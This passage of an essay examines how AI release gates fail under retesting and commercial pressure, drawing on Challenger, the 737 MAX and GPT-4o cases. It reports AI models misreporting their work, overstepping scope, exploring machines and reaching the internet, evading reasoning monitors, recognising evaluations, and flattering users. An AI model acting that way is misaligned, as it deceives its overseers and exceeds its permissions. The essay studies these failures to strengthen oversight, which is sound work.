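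CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the classifiers but applies the six-week delay to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly separates the six-week delay from the release pause. The release pause depends on the classifiers, so it could end before January or continue long after pretraining begins.

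Only the release pause clearly counts as failing a gate for public use. The limits on staff use are closer to a conditional pass for internal deployment. The pretraining delay wasn't a decision about a finished model, and Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

#### How a classifier can fall short without getting worse

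Suppose a misuse classifier misses one in 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. A company might accept that for an old model that gives mediocre hacking advice, but not for a new one that can carry out the attack. The same classifier would pass with the old model and fail with the new one. Anthropic continued to release models during the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

The company can improve the classifier and retest it without retraining the model behind it, but it has to measure false alarms as well as missed attacks. A classifier can stop more misuse simply by blocking more requests, including harmless ones. If the improved version wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would interrupt 20,000 of them instead of 5,000.

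#### What would justify a longer delay?

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring and is moving more than 100 others. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and set up restricted computing systems to make its most sensitive model weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue during the training delay.

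These measures could plausibly reduce risk, but they describe effort rather than results. Fixing 18,000 minor problems might help less than fixing one that would let a thief copy the weights. For the January decision, Anthropic could ask an outside team to try to steal the weights, and postpone pretraining again if the team succeeds. Amodei has not published a test of this kind. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could change them without breaking a promise.

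Anthropic doesn't appear to have named the models it held back, or said whether the one with limited staff use is among those waiting for release. It also hasn't published how much misuse its classifiers miss or the most they can miss for a release to go ahead. OpenAI left out the same two figures for GPT-6.1 Astra. Without them, outsiders can confirm that each company delayed something but can't judge whether the next release deserves to pass.

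### Passing by luck on a retest

Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a gate by luck. If its developers submit it five times, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

By the fourteenth attempt, it is more likely than not to have passed.

A pass after several failures is much weaker evidence that a system is safe than a pass at the first attempt. Suppose half of the systems submitted to a gate are safe, and developers resubmit failed systems without changing them. On each attempt, a safe system has a 90% chance of passing and an unsafe one has a 5% chance. A system that passes at the first attempt is then about 95% likely to be safe, but one that passes after three failures is only about 2% likely to be safe.

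| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

An approver who saw only the latest result would put the chance at 95% in every row. The organisation should therefore record every attempt, including abandoned ones, and show the record to the approver. A successful repair makes earlier failures less relevant, so the record should also explain what changed between attempts. The record should carry over to renamed versions and to successors built on the same base model, so that a team can't clear its history by changing a version number.

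Limiting the number of attempts also helps. With a limit of two, the unsafe system's chance of passing is just under 10%. After a second failure, the organisation could refuse another review until the team has made a substantial change and can explain why it should work.

Reviewers can instead set a stricter bar. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 5% over five attempts, they have to limit it to about 1% per attempt. If the permitted failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent would need to complete about 4,600 trials without a failure at each attempt, instead of 3,000. The longer test costs more to run and rejects more good systems. An agent that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 10% chance of passing it, compared with 22% for the 3,000-trial test.

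None of these measures is enough if the developers already know the questions. An unsafe agent that had a 5% chance of passing an unfamiliar test might have a 50% chance of passing one its engineers have studied for a month. Fresh tests solve this problem but take time to write. The furniture shop could write 300 hard conversations at the start, use 100 in the first review and keep the other 200 secret for two possible retests.

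Old tests are still useful for checking whether a known fault has returned. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. In separate work on models that carry out long tasks, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and explored other machines without a good reason. The replay is good evidence about those situations, but it can't show how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

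### Training against the failed test

Developers can also train a system on the test cases it failed, which may correct those failures without fixing their cause. If the engineers train the refund agent on its 18 wrongful refunds, most of which involved a supposed promise from staff, it may learn to refuse whenever someone mentions a promise. It would then do much better on the old test. But if the underlying fault is that the agent believes claims it can't check, a customer who says the courier has already collected a broken sofa would still get a refund.

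The engineers can test the repair by leaving one kind of trick out of the training. If wrongful refunds fall from 18% to 1% on the tricks used in training, but only from 18% to 16% on the one left out, the agent has learned to recognise particular tricks. If both rates fall to about 1%, the repair probably reached the cause, at least for similar tricks.

Dishonest reporting is harder to train away because the training depends on catching it. If a model is penalised whenever a grader notices a false statement in its reports, it can improve its score by telling the truth or by making statements that the grader can't check. Testers could find out which it is doing by comparing its reports with complete logs of its actions, including logs that the grader never saw.

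Training can also bring back an older fault. If GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped because it had learned to persist, penalizing it for overstepping could make it lazy again. A retest should therefore measure both faults, because a model could otherwise pass the scope test by giving up whenever a task becomes difficult.

OpenAI's plan to look for root causes was therefore sensible. One way is to test saved copies of the model from different points in training. Suppose false reports became common just after a set of tasks that rewarded confident summaries. The researchers could repeat the training without those tasks, and if false reports became rare, they would have good evidence that the tasks were a cause. This takes longer than training against the failed test, but it gives reviewers a reason to expect the repair to work in untested situations.

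The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gives reviewers another reason to be careful about retest scores. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so interprets similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the model may have behaved just as well in real use, and the scores alone can't show whether it did.

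### Can staff use a model that has failed for the public?

What happens to a system that fails should depend on why it failed. Anthropic's release pause concerns misuse classifiers, which mainly protect against malicious outsiders. Anthropic knows who its employees are, can monitor what they do and can end their access immediately. A model that is too easy for criminals to misuse might therefore be acceptable for staff to use, although a dishonest employee or a stolen account would still be a risk.

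Staff also need access to a failed model to find out what went wrong, and a strong model can help them improve safeguards. Anthropic is testing a rule that partly separates these uses from work on more powerful AI. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, staff may not use it for research that would make the next generation more capable. They may use it for security and safety work as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones.

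The argument for letting staff use a model is much weaker when the model oversteps its authority, because employees may give it access to source code, computing systems and other models. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that recent incidents with rogue agents came largely from internal evaluations, not customers. If 1,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day, and it takes an unauthorised action once in 10,000 tasks, the company should expect two such actions a day.

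Monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem. Mint reports that the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert about the model that reached the internet on September 20. That model contacted a public chatbot, but a model copying passwords could have done serious damage before anyone stopped it.

A dishonest model can also damage the research that later safety decisions depend on. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card warns that a model could change evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. Some of this would look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. If GPT-6.1 Astra had helped write the tests for its successor, for example, its tendency to misreport its work could have made those tests less reliable.

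Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside and outside the company, but described an "extremely high bar" for models it gives to users. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and its rules don't make entirely clear which reviews that would need. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the danger comes from a model getting around oversight.

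Amodei proposes closing this gap by law. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This power would cover models the public never sees, but it could also slow safety research if a company had to wait for permission before studying a dangerous fault.

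A company can reduce that conflict by treating sandbox research on a failed model separately from ordinary work, which relies on the behaviour that failed the test. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the safer rule is to let the research continue but stop the ordinary work until the model passes a new internal review.

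## Why are fail decisions put under pressure?

A reviewer who wants to fail a system has to argue for delaying the launch, which keeps customers waiting and may let a competitor get ahead. Everyone can see these consequences, while the harm that worries the reviewer may never happen. Even approvers who aren't reckless can give in to this pressure. Similar pressures shaped decisions about a space shuttle and an airliner long before frontier AI models needed approval.

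### A delay is certain and a disaster isn't

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend two months fixing it. The delay would cost $50 million in lost sales. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage, and the fix would remove that risk. The expected harm is

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

so the delay prevents four times as much harm as it costs. But the company might pay only a tenth of the damage, because victims often can't prove what caused their losses and a company can't pay out more than it owns. It then weighs an expected loss of $20 million against the $50 million and releases the model. On average the company gains $30 million and everyone else loses $180 million.

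The company would choose to wait only if it bore more than a quarter of the harm, or if the chance of an accident were above 2.5%. For society as a whole, waiting is worthwhile at any chance above 0.25%. When the chance is between 0.25% and 2.5%, waiting is therefore in the public's interest but not the company's.

| Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Company's share | Company's choice | Better for society |
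|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $2 million | Release | Release |
| 1% | $200 million | $20 million | Release | Wait |
| 5% | $1 billion | $100 million | Wait | Wait |

Experience won't correct the mistake quickly. If the company makes ten releases like this one, there is a 90% chance that none causes an accident. An approver who delayed all ten would have cost the company $500 million, would probably have no disaster to point to, and would probably look like a worse judge of risk than a colleague who released them all.

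Real approvers also don't know that the chance is 1%. Someone who wants to launch can argue that it is 0.2%. A hundred clean trials would be consistent with either figure, and at 0.2% release is the right choice for everybody.

### GPT-4o in 2024: a launch date set before the tests

A company makes a fail more expensive when it sets a launch date before it has the evidence. Once it has booked the event and briefed its customers, a delay costs more because of commitments it chose to make early.

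In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first big chance to apply the company's new procedure for catastrophic risks. According to a *Washington Post* investigation carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the safety tests had begun. Testers then compressed the tests into one week, despite complaints from staff. Three people said that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, says testers had nine days. Both figures could be right if they count different work.

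OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners, had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. This is good evidence that the launch date constrained the review, but not that GPT-4o was unsafe. The employees who complained had expected it to pass.

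Still, a short review limits which verdicts are practical. OpenAI warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results. If a worrying result had needed three weeks of laboratory work to interpret, the group couldn't have asked for that work without delaying the launch, so a verdict of "not enough evidence" would have been as disruptive as a fail.

One part of OpenAI's plan did reduce the pressure. In April, the company's leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already-tested version of GPT-4o. In the example above, such a fallback might cut the cost of holding the model back from $50 million to $5 million. The company would then hold the model back, even though it would still pay for only a tenth of any damage.

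### Who has to prove their case?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the verdict depends on who has to prove their case. At a certification gate, developers normally have to show that a system is safe enough. Under pressure, managers may instead ask reviewers to show that it is dangerous, and the same evidence then leads to a pass.

#### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints in the boosters. They wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers replied that O-rings had also been damaged on warm days. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it among themselves, and one of them told the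 head of engineering to put on his management hat. The managers then overruled their engineers and withdrew the company's objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He said the engineers had been expected at the meeting to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal flight review.

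The engineers' case against launching Challenger was stronger than it looked the night before the launch. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The commission's 1986 report also included the flights without damage. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, there would be about a one in 300 chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage. Under the normal burden of proof, nobody would have needed this calculation, because NASA would have had to show that the joints worked in freezing weather, and it had no flights that cold.

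#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a much less deadly version of the same choice in 2025, as it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and a small group of ordinary users liked it. However, some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good results.

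OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. By Sunday, two days later, something was clearly wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The company later said launching was "the wrong call". It said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". In other words, the testers had to prove there was a problem.

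The good results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now thinks can favour agreeable answers, and it also uses such ratings to help judge trials with users. A model that had learned to please people would therefore be likely to do well in the trial, so the expert testers may have been the only check without this bias.

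OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor in its account, so the case is better evidence about the burden of proof than about commercial pressure. The company responded by promising to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly because the model misreported its own work, which suggests the promise had some effect.

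### How small exceptions become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had largely followed the safety rules, but that years of small decisions had changed what they considered an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule.

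After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found for the first time that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The design didn't allow for any erosion. They studied the damage, decided that the ring still had a safety margin and that a second ring would back it up, and let the shuttle fly again. When they found erosion on later flights, it was familiar, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. In 1985 NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of problems with the joints, then waived it for the flights that followed.

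A run of safe flights is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if the joints had been bad enough to destroy one shuttle in every 25 flights on average, there would have been about a 38% chance that the first 24 flights all returned safely.

The same thing could happen with the refund agent. The furniture shop allows at most one improper refund above $50 in the hard test conversations. Suppose a new version makes two, and the approver lets it through because the launch is urgent and two is close to one. The next version makes three, which is only one more than the version already in use. After a few updates the agent could be making six, even though the shop reviewed every version.

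A larger fine could change the decision of the company in the $50 million example, because that company knows it is taking a serious risk. A fine would do much less to influence managers who sincerely think the system is safe, like those Vaughan describes. The presidential commission put more emphasis on schedule pressure and on Thiokol's wish to satisfy a major customer, but its account is compatible with Vaughan's. Vaughan accepted that NASA was under pressure to launch, but argued that the pressure had lasted so long that it had become part of what everyone thought reasonable.

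### Reviewers on the company's payroll: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft. These employees represent the regulator, but Boeing pays them. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined how this worked for the 737 MAX in its 2020 final report on the aircraft.

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. It wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Boeing therefore had good commercial reasons to treat the plane's new features as minor.

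One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, in line with official guidance. The committee found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about the test. Faulty sensor readings later triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

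In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents from the group of employees representing the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. The survey shows that many reviewers felt pressure during the MAX's certification, but not that it caused any particular mistake on the plane.

The FAA was also slow to ground the MAX once it was in service. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. It let airlines keep flying the plane, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

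Boeing said in response to the committee's report that it had learned hard lessons and made changes. A separate panel appointed by the US transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall. Company employees have certified many safe aircraft, so the MAX doesn't prove that delegation always fails.

The case also complicates the idea that companies take risks because other people bear the harm. By January 2020, Boeing estimated that grounding the MAX would cost more than $18 billion, so it would have saved a lot of money by fixing the plane first. Making a company pay for disasters helps only if the people who know about a danger tell the decision-makers, and the decision-makers believe them.

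### Skipping the gate: GPT-4 in India

Sometimes a company never asks its reviewers, so it has no decision to overrule. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said the board's job was to review models that reached certain capability thresholds, before their first release or a later deployment. It listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process.

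Several accounts indicate that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its public release without the safety board's approval. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Windows Central, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that an independent member of OpenAI's board of directors learned about the test from an employee after a board meeting that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director later found out that it had approved only one.

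In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said publicly that some staff thought Microsoft had put an inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into Bing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called this his only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft denied it. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later changed its answer and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The test is therefore well established, but the claim that it lacked approval depends on accounts from journalists and former insiders, which agree on that point.

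It is less clear whether a review would have prevented any harm. Fortune (2023) reports that users in India seem to have had trouble with Bing's chatbot months before February 2023, when it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. According to Semafor, someone at Microsoft first wrote that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without complaints, then acknowledged that the team had missed some. Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with earlier models, so the complaints may not have involved GPT-4. Either way, a small test had produced warnings that didn't reach the people preparing the launch.

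A skipped review is harder to detect than an overruled one. A director could at least ask to see the objection of a reviewer whom an approver overruled, but if a team bypasses the gate, the reviewers may not know there was anything to object to.

### Competitors change what a delay costs

The launch of Bing's chatbot also shows how competition can weaken a warning. OpenAI cautioned its partner Microsoft about the risks of building the chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023, one day after Google announced its own, Bard.

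In the earlier example, much of the $50 million might be sales lost to a rival that is already on the market. If the rival had to wait too, the same delay might cost the company only $10 million. That is less than the $20 million of harm it expects to pay for, so it would accept a rule that made both companies wait. Without such a rule, each company might release an unsafe model even though it would prefer that both wait.

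#### Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models outgrew the safeguards its policy required. The company dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, in version 3 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) doesn't directly mention the pause commitment in its announcement but explains why it thought the old approach had stopped working.

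Part of the problem was that the evidence of danger was inconclusive. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. In this "zone of ambiguity", Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but its doubts made it harder to convince outsiders, who wanted proof of danger.

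Anthropic also argued that it couldn't meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety rules. Anthropic says it could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

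These are good reasons to doubt that one company can build every safeguard it might need, but weaker reasons for giving up a promise to pause, because a company can stop training by itself even if it can't build security that can withstand state attackers. To justify giving up the promise, Anthropic also has to argue that a pause by one company wouldn't make the world safer.

The old policy seems to have created pressure in the other direction. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, since it couldn't launch certain models without stronger safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic replaces some requirements with public goals that it will grade itself on and describes as less than "hard commitments". An engineer who wants more time for a safeguard can still cite such a goal, but missing it doesn't automatically stop a launch. However, Anthropic changed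 the rule before reaching the hardest levels, when the rule wasn't holding back a finished model, and it published its reasons.

#### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Under the marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that would have failed could pass because a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

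OpenAI must still stay more protective than the competitor. This condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it allows a large drop. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective. Only the clause's ban on meaningfully increasing the overall risk would prevent this, and that depends on what counts as meaningful. If ten developers in turn each added 5% to the existing risk, none of them might consider its own step meaningful, but the total would rise by 63%.

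Reviewers may also take competitors into account without using the marginal-risk clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the risk from other companies' models as part of the ordinary evidence when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Only the marginal-risk clause requires a public acknowledgement, so outsiders might never find out if the group became slightly more lenient because a rival had released a less safe model.

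### Resignations and a lawsuit

Employees who think a company is ignoring a danger can object internally, warn the public or leave. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, described safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. When Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left later that year, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams, Fortune reported.

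In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

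People who resign in protest aren't a random sample of staff, so their statements can't show how common their views are. Those who stay have salaries and shares that may make them more forgiving of the company. A resignation can also make later fail decisions less likely, because the reviewer most willing to object has left.

#### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit, the first by a state over the cyberattacks, accuses the company of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and Bonta blames the company's culture, according to the Los Angeles Times'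 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

One allegation closely resembles Vaughan's account of NASA. Bonta's office says that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If that is true, each escape without serious consequences may have made the next one seem more acceptable. The 80 or more incidents the state alleges can't establish this alone, because a high count could also mean that OpenAI searched hard for problems and recorded everything it found. Records of what managers decided after each incident would be much better evidence.

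OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. But Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, the Los Angeles Times reports.

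Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. Taking those profits would target the gain from moving fast. In the $50 million example, a company that expected to lose its extra sales would gain nothing by releasing early, whatever share of the harm it paid for. But the company would have to find the threat credible before the launch, and this lawsuit came about four months after the attack.

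California has a financial interest in the AI industry's growth. AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued anyway, but a government that depends on an industry's success can face some of the same pressure as the industry's executives.

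### When is the pressure to release justified?

A wrongful fail also does harm. The $50 million example counted the company's lost sales but not what users would lose by waiting. Companies don't capture all the benefits of their products, just as they don't bear all the harm. If a two-month delay also deprived users of $250 million worth of saved time or better medical advice, the total cost of waiting would be $300 million. That exceeds the $200 million of expected harm, so releasing the model would be better. Reviewers who look only at danger will miss this, and patients who would have benefited from a delayed tool may never know to complain.

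OpenAI has a broader argument for releasing models. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have written that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed and society becomes better able to withstand problems. They compare this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without a ban on driving. The comparison works well for harms that are small and frequent enough to learn from, but it is less reassuring about a model whose first failure could be a disaster, because society would have no chance to adapt beforehand.

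Whether a company lowers the total risk by waiting alone depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is criminals misusing a model, and a rival already sells an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, the delay prevents little because most of them can use the rival's. But if the model itself might break into other companies' systems, each additional model adds its own risk. If two companies each run a 1% risk of such an accident, the combined risk is about 2%. If one of them waits until it has fixed the problem, the total falls to 1%, even if the other goes ahead. The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" is therefore much weaker for accidents like the Hugging Face breach than for misuse.

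If only one company delays deployment, the delay could backfire by giving a careless competitor more money and influence. Anthropic's concern that the least careful companies could set the pace is reasonable but hard to test, and every developer can believe that it is the careful one.

Companies sometimes hold models back despite these pressures. In August 2025, Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 only in a private preview to selected customers after its testers reported "ugly" safety findings, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025). Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive had sped up the testing and release of DeepSeek's R1. The contrast suggests that bad test results influenced Microsoft's decision to restrict Grok 4.

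The circumstances also kept the commercial risk of caution relatively low. Microsoft had plenty of other models to sell when it restricted Grok 4. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, much as it had arranged a fallback for GPT-4o in 2024. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, is harder to explain this way. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but it risked letting competitors pull ahead during the pause.

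## What makes a fail decision hold?

A fail decision holds if the people who want to launch can't reverse it without new evidence. Most protections make a reversal slower or more visible, or require the agreement of someone with less to gain from the launch. A company can set up some of these itself, but others depend on outside evaluators or the law.

### Protections inside the company

#### Criteria fixed before testing

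If a team writes down the passing score before it sees any results, it can't quietly lower the score to fit them. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that without "hard constraints" a company can easily talk itself into cutting safety work short to keep up with its rivals.

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US heart and lung trials published before and after 2000, around when researchers began registering their main outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials showed a significant benefit, but only two of the 25 later ones did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration may not explain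 the whole drop.

A company can get around fixed criteria by making them vague or rewriting them. Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold for automated AI research took effect one week before the date of the models that its August Risk Report assessed. If the report had given the result under both wordings, readers could have better judged the effect of the change.

#### A reviewer outside the product line

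The furniture shop's risk analyst didn't help build the refund agent. But if she reports to the head of customer operations, who wants to deploy the agent, failing it could still damage her career. She would be safer with a different boss and a budget that the product team doesn't control.

A reviewer's incentives can matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in which researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and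 the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed all three conditions together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

Managers can defeat an independent review without overruling the reviewer. They can assign too few staff to it, or deliver the evidence too late for anyone to examine it properly before the launch.

#### Vetoes and second signatures

A second-signature rule blocks a release unless the reviewer agrees, whereas a veto lets it go ahead unless the reviewer objects. If the reviewer is ill or hasn't finished reading, only the signature rule stops the release.

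Suppose a system needs two approvers' signatures to pass, and each approver would give in to pressure on one unsafe system in five. If they decide independently, both give in on only 4% of unsafe systems. If the second copies the first in half of all cases, both give in on 12%. Requiring a second signature also blocks more safe systems. If each approver wrongly refuses one safe system in ten, two approvers deciding independently will block 19% of them.

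The evidence for joint approval is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora had volunteers play a bribery game and found that requiring two people to decide together increased corruption. A small-stakes game is very different from conditions at a frontier AI company, but the result is a reason to doubt that two signatures are always safer than one.

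At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports together. A chief executive could weaken a rule like this by replacing an officer who refuses to sign. Giving the board sole power to remove the officer and appoint a successor would better protect the officer.

#### Written reasons for an override

A company can let an executive overrule a reviewer only after explaining why in writing. The US Food and Drug Administration did something similar in 2016, when Janet Woodcock, head of its drug centre, approved eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease. The agency's reviewers thought the evidence, mainly from a trial of 12 boys, was inadequate. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed, but the commissioner let the approval stand. The agency published the memos from both sides.

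The appeal didn't stop the approval, but anyone could find out who had overruled whom and why. A written reason protects a fail decision only if the executive expects somebody to read it and cares what they think.

An executive can get around the rule with a sentence such as "the benefits outweigh the risks". A better rule would make the executive name the finding they reject and state what evidence would prove them wrong. At the furniture shop, the approver might write: "I expect at most 32 wrongful refunds a month. If we count more than 50, the reviewer was right and I will switch refunds off."

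#### Protected channels for dissent

Staff may know that a manager has ignored a fail, or has never asked for a review. Anthropic's policy gives them more than one person to tell, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect people from retaliation if they report problems, and its contracts can't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

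Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented wrongdoing, because staff may report more in companies that already behave well.

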